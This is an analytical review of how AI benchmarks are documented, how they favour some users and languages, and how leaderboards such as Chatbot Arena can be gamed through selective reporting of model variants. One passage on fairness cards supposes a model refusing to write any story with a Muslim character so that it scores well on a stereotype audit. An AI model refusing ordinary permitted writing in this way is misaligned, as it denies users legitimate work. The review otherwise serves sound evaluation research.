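In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe finding two reports that gave scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they knew that the testers had used different harnesses but still couldn't decide which number to cite.

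They then audited the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four static ones with fixed questions. One auditor read each paper and its code repository and scored each of five fields 0, 0.5 or 1. The overall score is the average of the fields that apply.

| Field | What the auditor looked for | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Exact version, the items used and the version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
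| Harness | Software version, tools, stopping rule and computing environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | How the model produced its answers, and how many attempts it had | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

SWE-bench, the parent of the benchmark that had caused the trouble, shows how the scoring worked. It gives a model a real issue from an open-source software project and asks for a change to the code that resolves it. The auditor scored the original paper as follows:

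- **Identity: 0.5.** The paper gives the number of problems (2,294), says where to find them, and explains that a solution must pass all the relevant tests. It gives no version number for the problems or the grader.
- **Harness: 0.** The creators gave each model a prompt and asked for a solution, so there were no tools or stopping rules to describe. Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered "not applicable" but settled on "absent".
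- **Model settings: 0.5.** The models used greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token, and had one attempt per problem. The paper omits the date of the test and the software that ran the open model.
- **Cost: 0.** The paper says how long the creators' own model took to train, but nothing about the cost of running the benchmark.
- **Failures: 0.** The paper discusses typical weaknesses, such as a tendency to make short and simple edits, without counting them.

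The total is 1 out of 5, or 0.20.

Several of these decisions could have gone the other way. Under the written scoring rules, a paper discloses its model settings if it names the decoding method and the number of attempts, and the SWE-bench paper does both. AgentBench, another agent benchmark, received full marks on this field despite similar omissions. MBPP, a static programming test, received full marks on cost for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench received none for the same kind of information. SWE-bench would have scored 0.50 if the auditor had been equally generous to it on both fields.

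The score for any one paper is uncertain, but the averages are less so. The agent average combines 40 marks (eight papers, five fields each), so changing one mark by half a point moves it by 0.0125. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three marks in either direction, which would move the average by less than 0.04. But twelve famous papers, most of them several years old, can't represent the whole field. The SWE-bench paper, for example, came out before most of the harnesses that people now use with it.

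The gap between agent and static benchmarks in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's data comes mainly from the cost and identity fields. They attribute part of it to the harness field, which applies only to agents, but the agent papers scored higher on that field (0.44) than they did overall (0.38), so removing it would lower their average to 0.36.

None of the eight agent papers reports what it cost to run the models, although a full run can cost thousands of dollars per model. This cost also gives testers a reason to run only some of the tasks, and a reader who doesn't know that tasks were left out may mistake the result for a score on the full benchmark. None of the eight identifies its computing environment by a digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents change. Some papers give a tag instead, but the maintainers can later attach the same tag to different software.

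### Settings missing from published results

A benchmark's own paper contains only the first few of its results, and other people produce the rest, often over several years. For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues analysed a collection that, in June 2026, held 101,955 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped results for the same model, benchmark and metric into 50,461 entries, and 96.5% of these triggered a warning about missing settings.

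Nearly all of these warnings come from two missing settings, the maximum reply length (absent from 95.6% of entries) and the temperature (absent from 93.9%). Entries for agent benchmarks never included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent. In a guide for developers, EvalEval notes that only about 3% of scores have a fully documented set-up, so "even modest disclosure stands out".

Only about 6% of entries include the sampling temperature, compared with the 23% reported by Batzner and colleagues. Their figure is an average over source formats, so a small, well-documented source counts as much as a very large leaderboard. The 6% figure is closer to the chance that a score picked at random comes with its temperature.

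Developers appear to disclose less than outsiders do. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' records contained none. The zero may partly reflect how the records were compiled, because somebody who copies a table from a launch announcement into a database gets the scores without the settings, even if the developer lists them in an appendix elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That may well be right, but the sources could still have missed settings that developers published elsewhere. Checking a sample of the 180 cases against the developers' original reports would help to show how often that happened.

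### Why the median benchmark looks almost undocumented

The median completeness score across all 635 benchmarks in Evaluation Cards is 10.7%, or 3 of 28 fields. Reuel and colleagues conclude that documentation is thin.

However, the score depends heavily on whether a benchmark has an Auto-BenchmarkCard, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. For GPT-5's benchmarks, the score was 93% with a card and 11% without.

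The median is the score of the benchmark in the middle of the ranking. Two-thirds of the benchmarks had no card, so the middle one almost certainly had none either. If the project generated cards for another 107 benchmarks, just over half would have one, and the median could rise from 11% to around 90% even if the benchmarks' creators added no documentation.

Two of the 28 fields are empty for every benchmark in the collection: the link to a plan registered in advance, and the note on whether anyone still maintains the test. The highest possible score is therefore currently 26 out of 28, or 93%, which MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, achieves.

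Neither number is a good measure of how much benchmark creators have disclosed. The low one is low mostly because nobody has made a card, and the high one is high mostly because a language model found something to put in each field. BetterBench's average documentation score of 10.1 out of 15 is probably a better guide because people read the original material, but it covers only 24 popular benchmarks.

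### Do different testers get the same score?

Missing settings would matter less if several organisations tested each model and got similar results, but this rarely happens. Reuel and colleagues found 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and 98.2% of them had results from only one party.

The party reporting a result is often not the developer. For example, outsiders reported 186 of the 213 results for GPT-5. Results that come only from developers are most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The low share for safety benchmarks is encouraging, though a single outsider can also make mistakes.

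Evaluation Cards gives two figures, 7.2% and 51.9%, for how often testers disagree when there is more than one. Both use the same 5% threshold but different denominators.

The first figure starts from all the pairs with more than one reporter. These make up 1.8% of the total, or about 900 pairs, and scores diverged in 7.2% of them, which is about 65. The second figure starts from 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. Scores diverged in 94 of these groups, or 51.9%. (A pair can have several metrics, which is how 65 pairs can contain 94 disagreements.)

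If those 181 groups are all the comparable results in the collection, at least 700 of the 900 pairs have nothing to compare. For example, one organisation might have reported accuracy on the whole test and another only on the algebra questions. The 7.2% figure in effect counts such pairs as agreement. The 51.9% figure better reflects how often two organisations get noticeably different scores from the same measurement.

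However, the 181 groups aren't a random sample, so they don't show that half of all benchmark scores are unreliable. People may be more inclined to retest a model when a score looks odd. Mistakes in matching benchmark names also distort the count, since merging two different tests creates false disagreements and splitting one test into two hides real ones.

These counts are uncertain. For MMLU-Pro, Reuel and colleagues write that scores from different organisations diverged for 6 models, but a panel they reproduce from the tool's interface shows divergence for 82 of the 172 models compared. They don't explain the difference.

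Some of the individual gaps are very large. The model QwQ-32B scored 76.4 on MMLU-Pro in tests by the company Artificial Analysis and 12.0 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Llama 3.2 has scores of 20.9% and 61.8%, but it is a family of models of different sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one. A complete record of each run would show which model each organisation tested.

### What better documentation would and would not fix

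The surveys agree most clearly that the information needed to reproduce results is often missing. Most of the popular benchmarks had no script for reproducing their results, none of the agent papers fully specified its computing environment, and very few published scores come with even the most basic settings. As a result, readers often can't tell how a particular score was produced. Definitions and general descriptions are documented better, so readers can usually find out what a benchmark is about.

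Much of this would be easy to fix. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave zeros only for missing information, and they found no false statements in the twelve papers. They recommend that the harness save the details automatically after each run, and they wrote additions of around 30 lines that do this for two existing harnesses. This seems more promising than asking researchers to remember their settings when they write up the results months later. But people would still have to define what a benchmark measures and justify the choice of questions.

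A fully documented test can still be a bad one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that a paper could get full marks under their scoring despite using the wrong benchmark for its question or a model that had trained on the answers. A paper that scores 0.20 may also describe careful work that the researchers didn't fully document. A version number and a complete record of every run would not have fixed CORE-Bench's faulty grader, although they might have helped somebody find the fault sooner.

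In BetterBench, benchmarks with higher design scores also tended to have higher scores for usability, which combines implementation, documentation and maintenance (the correlation was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is weak evidence that documentation is a fair proxy for quality, because many of the design criteria are themselves about documentation, such as whether the creators describe how to interpret the score, and the same reviewers marked both halves. Diligent creators would do well on both even if their questions were poor. None of the four surveys compared documentation scores with the number of wrong answers in each benchmark's answer key, or with how well its scores predict performance in real use, either of which would be a more convincing test.

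## Does a benchmark represent some people better than others?

Suppose a reading test includes a question about when a treaty took effect, and the answer key gives "April 21, 1898". A model answers "21 April 1898", which is how someone in Britain or India would usually write the date. If the grader only compares text, the model gets no credit for a correct date written the way its user would want. Even with full documentation and an error-free answer key, the benchmark's score would be a worse guide for a British or Indian user than for an American.

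A benchmark acquires a default user even if nobody intends it. People who write test items use the spelling and units they grew up with, and their sources, such as American exams or the English Wikipedia, determine which places and laws come up. The annotators' judgements and the wordings that the grader accepts also shape this default user.

### An audit of 16 resources

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, audited 11 text benchmarks and five large collections of captioned images for that default user, along seven dimensions. They distinguish source users, whose writing and judgements went into a resource, from target users, whose needs the scores are supposed to serve. For a medical test built from American licensing exams, the source users are American exam writers, but a hospital in Kenya may be relying on the score.

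| Dimension | What the researchers examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Language and locale | Spelling, dates, times and units in the text benchmarks | American-centred forms are 62.4% to 94.4% of matches |
| Geographic visibility | Countries named in the image captions | The United States leads in four of five collections |
| Socioeconomic structure | Whether richer countries appear more often | Correlation of 0.78 with share of world GDP |
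| Source users | Who produced the content | All 16 document this in a form others can inspect |
| Target users | Whom the results are meant to inform | All 16 mention this, none in a form others can inspect |
| Annotators | Who labelled the data, and on what terms | Nine mention this, none in a form others can inspect |
| Accepted answers | How the scoring treats equivalent answers | Twelve mention this, eleven in a form others can inspect |

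For the first dimension, software searched every item for American spellings, month-first dates, twelve-hour times and US units such as miles, and for their alternatives. The American-centred share is the proportion of all matches that were American-centred. It was lowest for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and highest for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

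That share ignores items with no match, so it needs to be read alongside coverage, the percentage of items with at least one match. TruthfulQA's coverage is 7.59%, or about 62 of its 817 questions. Its 94.4% share therefore describes only those questions, and these signals don't show where in the English-speaking world the other 755 come from. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 78.08% coverage, so the conventions appear in most of its items.

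The label "American-centred" is also imprecise. Many Australians and Indians use the twelve-hour clock, and American scientists use metric units. That overlap may be why ARC-Challenge (22.5%), MedQA (44.3%) and MMLU-Pro (47.3%), which contain a lot of science or medicine, lose their American majority once spelling is left out. The other eight benchmarks keep theirs. An American default in everyday material seems well established, but counting spellings cannot show that anyone received a misleading score, since a model that can add miles can probably add kilometres too.

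Two annotators gave each resource 0 if its documentation ignored a topic, 1 for an explicit statement, and 2 for something a reader could inspect, such as a metadata field. All 16 resources scored 2 for source users and 1 for target users. Their creators mention an audience or a setting but provide nothing a reader could use to check whether the test suits it. This is not necessarily a shortcoming, because a plain sentence naming the intended users would also score 1 and might be all that some readers need. Only four of the 16 mention locale conventions.

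The image collections are better known as training data than as tests, so their results bear less directly on scores. The United States accounts for 13.55% to 21.18% of identified countries in the four collections it leads. Iceland leads the fifth with 10.24%, but the GDP comparison, which covers only countries with at least a million people, excludes it. In captions from Wikipedia, the American share fell from 20.0% in English to 8.5% in a mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese.

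### Right answers that lose marks

Nayeem and Rafiei also tested the treaty problem directly. They took reference answers from DROP, changed only the spelling or the date order, and ran both versions through the official grader. Exact-match accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3%.

The experiment did not test any models. The original answers scored 100% because the researchers kept only those that earned full marks. The result rests on 12 pairs of answers from 11 questions. Eight of the altered answers lost their marks and four kept them, and the 95% interval for the fall is 36 to 92 percentage points. The experiment shows that the grader rejects some valid answers. It doesn't show how many marks real models lose this way, because nobody measured how often they write such answers.

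DROP has a second, more lenient measure that gives partial credit for shared words, and the altered answers scored 77.2% on it. The six answers with reordered dates lost no points, because they still contained the same words. The six with changed spellings lost 45.7 points on average, because "colour" and "color" count as different words.

TruthfulQA's text-similarity grader was less strict. It checks whether a reply is closer to a correct reference answer than to an incorrect one, and by two of its measures 97.0% of answers passed both before and after the changes. So the penalty depends on the marking rule, and a benchmark's creator can reduce it by listing accepted variants. A person needs to check the list, though. The researchers had to remove four of their own candidate substitutions because they altered proper names, including the drink brand Flavor-Aid and the World Health Organization.

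### Whose judgement becomes the answer key

Judgments of whether a joke is offensive or a reply is helpful depend more on who makes them than judgments about dates and spellings, which have a finite list of valid forms. Data statements are already meant to describe the annotators, and a reader would also want to know how the creators recruited and paid them. Seven of the 16 resources in the audit give no such information.

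It is often just as hard to find out about the people whose words or voices are in a dataset. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) checked the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices against 143 indicators. Only a few documented their practices on consent, privacy and harmful content. Datasets that researchers had collected directly or through crowdsourcing were more likely to do so. A "no" for consent means that the information is missing, so people may still have consented. Not all of these datasets are benchmarks, but a benchmark built from one inherits the gaps in its documentation.

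Published benchmarks usually omit disagreement between annotators. Suppose five people judge whether a joke about a religious minority is offensive, and three say no. Under a majority vote, the recorded answer is "not offensive", and a model that calls the joke offensive is marked wrong. If members of the minority make up 10% of the annotators and the creators pick five at random for each item, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them sees a given joke. The chance that they form a majority is below 1%. Hiring more annotators from the same pool would make the recorded answer more stable but no more representative.

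Creators could publish the individual labels, along with any background the annotators agree to share, and report how well a model matches each group. This puts annotators' privacy at risk when a group is small. It also makes sense only for some items. When annotators disagree about a joke, their disagreement may be the most informative thing about the item, but when they disagree about the answer to a sum, at least one of them has made a mistake that the creators should find.

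### Lost in translation

Translating a benchmark may not make it serve more people, because a translated item can test something different from the original. This has happened in some safety tests.

In the Stanford University study *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on MultiJail, a set of 315 mostly harmful requests in English and nine other languages. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten replies to each request. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, including all those of Grok and DeepSeek, although earlier work had found models less safe in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Javanese.

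A failure rate alone cannot explain such a pattern, because it combines the effects of the AI system, the language and the wording of the request. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that separately estimates how safely each system behaves, how hard each request is, and how much harder each language is overall. The remaining difference is the extra difficulty of a particular request in a particular language. By this measure, 44% of the requests they compared were harder to answer safely in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

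Some of the requests had been mistranslated. "Hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and "roofie a drink" (to drug it) had become "steal a drink". A model's explanation of how to warm up a car doesn't show whether it would help a car thief. Three volunteers, native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali, rated 945 translations and found that 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had notable problems.

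Still, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the extra difficulty. The volunteers also looked at 30 requests with perfect translations but extreme results, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned the FBI or Social Security numbers, which mean less outside the United States. Others sounded less threatening in the new language. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues treat culture as a plausible but unconfirmed cause. Their results give more reason to distrust particular translated items than to dismiss every translated safety test.

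The overall gap may also be smaller for newer models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores on 670 English prompts with scores on the full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the full set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell the most, from 0.65 to 0.53.

These figures understate the difference because a quarter of the full set is English. To average 0.53 overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash must have scored about 0.49 in the other three languages (4 × 0.53 − 0.65 = 1.47, divided by 3), about 0.16 below its English score of 0.65. Both DeepSeek models did slightly better on the full set than in English, which is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found.

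### Differential item functioning

When people do worse on the translated version of an item, the translation may be at fault, or they may know less about the subject. Test designers separate these explanations by comparing people of equal overall ability. If one group is still less likely to get the item right, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF). *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes this from "impact", the plain difference between two groups' results.

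The usual method is the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, which *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) discusses as a way to study test items. Suppose 800 pupils take a mathematics test, half in English and half in Spanish. One item reads, "Pencils cost a quarter each. How many can Ana buy with three dollars?" The translator translated "a quarter" as "un cuarto", which means a fourth, so pupils reading in Spanish have to guess a fourth of what. An analyst sorts the pupils into three bands by total score.

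| Band | English: right | English: wrong | Spanish: right | Spanish: wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 40 | 60 | 140 | 2.33 |
| Middle | 84 | 36 | 60 | 60 | 2.33 |
| High | 180 | 20 | 64 | 16 | 2.25 |

Overall, 76% of the English group and 46% of the Spanish group got the item right. This 30-point gap is called the impact. But the English group includes more high scorers, so some of the gap would exist even if the translation were perfect.

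The odds of success are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In the low band they are 40/40 = 1 in English and 60/140 = 0.43 in Spanish, which gives an odds ratio of 2.33. The Mantel–Haenszel formula combines the bands into one ratio:

Odds ratio = Σ(A × D ÷ N) ÷ Σ(B × C ÷ N)

A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers in English, C and D are the same counts in Spanish, and N is the number of pupils in the band. For the pencil item, the formula gives (20 + 21 + 10.29) ÷ (8.57 + 9 + 4.57) = 2.32. Among pupils of similar ability, the odds of a right answer are more than twice as high in English as in Spanish.

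A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. *What is the information in the DIF analysis output?*, a help page, gives the cut-offs of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. DIF is negligible if the ratio is between 0.65 and 1.53. The pencil item falls in the most serious category, which starts at about 1.9 and also requires the ratio to be clearly above what chance could produce.

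The gaps within the bands are 20, 20 and 10 percentage points. Their average, weighted by the number of Spanish-version pupils in each band, is 18 points. The remaining 12 points of the original gap reflect the difference in ability between the groups.

A reviewer would spot the fault in the pencil item at once, but a flagged item can be sound. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 items written for American school tests. They found that many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test's designers had included on purpose. For instance, if one group of pupils had spent less time on geometry, a geometry item might show DIF and still belong in the test.

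### When the test-takers are models

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used just over 100 models to look for differential item functioning (DIF) in two translated benchmarks. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU contains exam questions, which the study used in seven languages. After allowing for how hard each language was overall, 48.3% of the MGSM items tested and 31.8% of the Global MMLU items were significantly easier or harder than in English. For Swahili, the figures were 63% for MGSM and 69% for Global MMLU. In the flagged items, the chance of a right answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points on average.

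Those rates are high, but they don't mean that half the translations are wrong. A pupil normally takes only one version of a test, whereas the same model can take both. That removes some of the uncertainty about who is being compared, but a model may really be worse at mathematics in Swahili, so we can't use its ability in English to judge how well it should do in Swahili. The researchers dealt with this by using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as a fixed reference.

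The method can find uneven translation but not uniformly bad translation, because it relies on those reference items being sound. If a translator had made every item a little more confusing, the reference items would have become harder along with the rest, and the fault would look like a weakness of the models in Swahili.

Contamination can also cause DIF. A model that has memorised the English original may fail on a perfect translation, and the difference would look like a translation error.

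Models are also few and often closely related. The 61 configurations in the Stanford study came from 16 models, and many openly available models are adaptations of the same few originals, so a hundred such models provide less evidence than a hundred pupils. When Zhang and colleagues tried the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, they could not calculate a result for about 32% of item-language combinations because some bands were empty or nearly empty. On a worst-case reading, almost every item fell into the most serious ETS category, whose cut-offs assume much smaller differences between groups. Zhang and colleagues used the procedure only as a rough check on other methods.

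Dhar, Peng and Søgaard tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Stronger models might handle awkward translations that these models could not, so the paper's percentages should not be applied to the latest models without a new test.

Researchers can also treat families of models as the groups. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, compared five families, including Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks. They rescored the models on the half of the items with the least differential item functioning (DIF), keeping the same mix of subjects and difficulty. Overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% swapped places. With random halves, typically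 11.4% to 25.2% of these pairs swapped on those four benchmarks. No family gained consistently, and Zheng and Yang caution that a large difference between families does not make an item unfair.

The biggest change is in who a bad translation harms. A pupil who gets a badly translated test item may lose a place at a university, whereas a badly translated benchmark item can harm people who rely on the model's score. A Swahili speaker may choose a worse system, or reject a good one, because the score partly reflects the translation.

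### Disclosing the test behind a fairness claim

Many fairness claims about AI come from tests for stereotypes or unequal treatment, and these tests have default assumptions of their own. In the position paper *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) show how much the results can depend on the choice of prompt.

Researchers had one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 3,200 short texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. A program counted the texts that contained stereotyped keywords, and the researchers imagined an auditor who would flag the model if the rate for any group exceeded 5%. When the model continued a story, all four groups exceeded that limit, and the highest rate was 23%. When it wrote a personnel memo, the highest rate was 4%, so two honest auditors who chose different writing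 tasks could have published opposite verdicts on the same model.

The memo result is less certain than the story result. Each rate comes from 200 texts, so 4% is eight texts, and the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%. The auditor would have cleared the model on evidence that could not rule out a failure. But the difference between 4% and 23% is far too large to be chance.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose a Fairness Card to accompany any release of a generative model or system, and any paper that claims to have improved fairness. Exploratory research is exempt. The card has eight mandatory fields:

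- the model and the system around it, including differences between the two
- intended uses and users
- the harms considered, and from whose perspective
- the groups compared, including combinations such as Muslim women
- the test procedure, with prompts, settings and the treatment of refusals
- the metrics, scoring rules and pass marks
- attempts to reduce bias, and their side effects
- plans for monitoring after release

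The item on refusals closes a loophole. A model that refuses to write any story with a Muslim character produces no stereotypes about Muslims, so an audit that discards refusals would give it an excellent score. The metrics field would also include details of any human raters. Academic papers could use a shorter card, while companies would have to cover the product people actually use. A company that cannot release its data would explain why and still disclose the procedure.

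One objection is that companies will treat the card as a formality and then cite it as proof of fairness. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises disclosure and leaves the definition of fairness open, so that people can see what they disagree about. This is a better answer to the worry that the card imposes one definition than to the objection that companies will misuse it. They concede that a developer could still pick flattering prompts. Reporting several families of prompts, as developers who use the card are expected to do, makes this harder. Registering the choice of prompts in advance, as in PREP-Eval, would also help.

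### Nobody can represent everyone

A benchmark creator might fairly object that a test can't represent every group and still measure each one reliably. There are thousands of languages, each with regional varieties and speakers of different ages and professions. If 1,000 items were split equally among 200 groups, each group would have only five items, and a single answer would move its score by 20 points.

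A benchmark's creator can state whom the test represents. Nayeem and Rafiei propose a checklist with six fields: source users, target users, annotators, locale conventions, the treatment of equivalent answers, and information for tracing the sources. For a translated mathematics test, the entry on target users might read, "This test supports comparisons between models on American school problems translated into Telugu. It does not show how well a model helps pupils with the problems in Telugu-language textbooks." The creator could write that entry in a few minutes. It would keep readers from treating the score as a measure of that help, a mistake that even a full description of the test harness would not reveal.

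An American default can be appropriate in a benchmark, and a test of American tax law should have one. The default becomes a problem when someone uses the score to support a claim about people the test leaves out.

A statement of this kind does little for those people directly. If every benchmark in a field were labeled as representing speakers of American English, a Telugu speaker would learn only that none of the scores applied to her. A buyer in Hyderabad would at least know to run a separate test, but somebody would have to write it. Translating an existing test keeps the items comparable across languages but also carries over the original's assumptions. Writing new items in Telugu avoids those assumptions, but the scores have no exact counterpart in English. Zhang and colleagues would like a multilingual safety benchmark that is natively written, comparable across languages and less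 ambiguous, and they report that none yet exists.

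## Are competing models tested on equal terms?

A test can suit all its users and still be unfair to the companies whose models it ranks. One developer may test more versions of its model than its rivals can, run it under better conditions, or pay for the test and see the answers.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now run by a company called Arena, is a leaderboard without a fixed list of questions. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into scores, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that one model beats the other:

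P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

With a 100-point lead, a model should win about 64% of its battles. With a 17-point lead, it should win about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers and found that some developers tested several unreleased variants of a model at once, under anonymous labels, and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it launched Llama 4, plus 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

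Battles also give developers prompts from real users, which are useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. One reason is that Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while those from the small company Reka reached at most 3.3%.

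The researchers trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data to measure how much it helps. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that this doesn't show a gain on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a judge model. That is correct, but it would be surprising if training on Arena prompts helped on ArenaHard and not at all on the leaderboard.

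Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in the leaderboard's battles, and their developers had not been notified.

Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than proprietary ones.

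### How picking the best score inflates it

If a developer enters ten equally good variants, their scores will still differ because each variant meets different prompts and voters. Let s be the standard deviation of this random error. The chance that one variant scores less than x above its true value is Φ(x/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the chance that all ten do is Φ(x/s)¹⁰. This equals one half when x is 1.50s, so the best score of the ten has an even chance of being at least 1.5s too high. On average, it is 1.54s too high.

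On Arena, s depends on the number of votes. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a win rate has a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, one point of Arena score corresponds to about 0.144 percentage points, so s is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000.

| Equally good variants tested | Average inflation of the best score | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
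|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85s | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54s | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00s | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25s | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena's leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish only the higher score gains four places from that noise.

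The paper's simulations suggested much larger gains, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores are spread. The objection seems right, since ten equally good variants would produce a 100-point gain only if s were 65. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table. We can infer little about quality from inflation of that size, but it can change the order of a crowded leaderboard.

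Variants usually differ in quality, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. If true quality varied as much as the noise does after 1,000 votes, the top scorer among ten variants would appear about 24 points better than the average variant. About half of that lead would be real and the rest would be noise, and a rival with only one entry would get neither.

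The variant Arena's voters like best may also differ from the product people can use. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer and that they would add the publicly downloadable version.

### What Arena disputed and what it changed

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also noted that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply, it promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants, so a developer reading the old policy could easily have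 missed the option.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to about the share of open models. Arena puts it at 40.9% and accuses the researchers of reporting 8.8%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the researchers' figure for open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%.

In May 2025, LMArena, as the organisation was then called, wrote into its policy that developers could test several variants of a model. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. That September, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a "preliminary" label for any model first tested anonymously, regardless of how many variants the developer had tested.

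Fresh votes help because they played no part in selecting the model. If the best of ten variants starts with 1,000 votes and a score inflated by 17 points, adding 2,000 fresh votes reduces the inflation to about 6 points. Discarding the original votes would remove it altogether.

By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also required developers who offered a model early through Arena to confirm in writing that it was identical to the version they would release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

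The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, fully adopts only one of the five changes that Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommended change | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena publishes scores for public models but sends results for unreleased ones privately to the developer, who can also withdraw them |
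| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap; the limit is the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quota |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

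Arena has also become less specific about sharing data. In its 2025 policy, it promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it. It now promises "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". Without all the votes, outsiders would find it harder to repeat the kind of analysis that prompted the changes.

### The same settings or the best settings?

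Equal access doesn't guarantee a fair comparison if the models run under different conditions. On CORE-Bench, changing the harness seems to have raised the same model's score by roughly 36 points. Moghadasi and Ghaderi were puzzled by the two conflicting SWE-bench Verified reports, one of which had used the benchmark's official agent loop and the other its own. The maintainers had since retagged the official loop, so it was hard to establish which version the first report had used. The two reports were not a controlled comparison, and other settings may have contributed to the ten-point gap between them.

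The number of attempts can matter even more. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt will score about 30% with one attempt per problem. If testers count a problem as solved when any of four independent attempts succeeds, the same model will score about 76% (1 − 0.7⁴).

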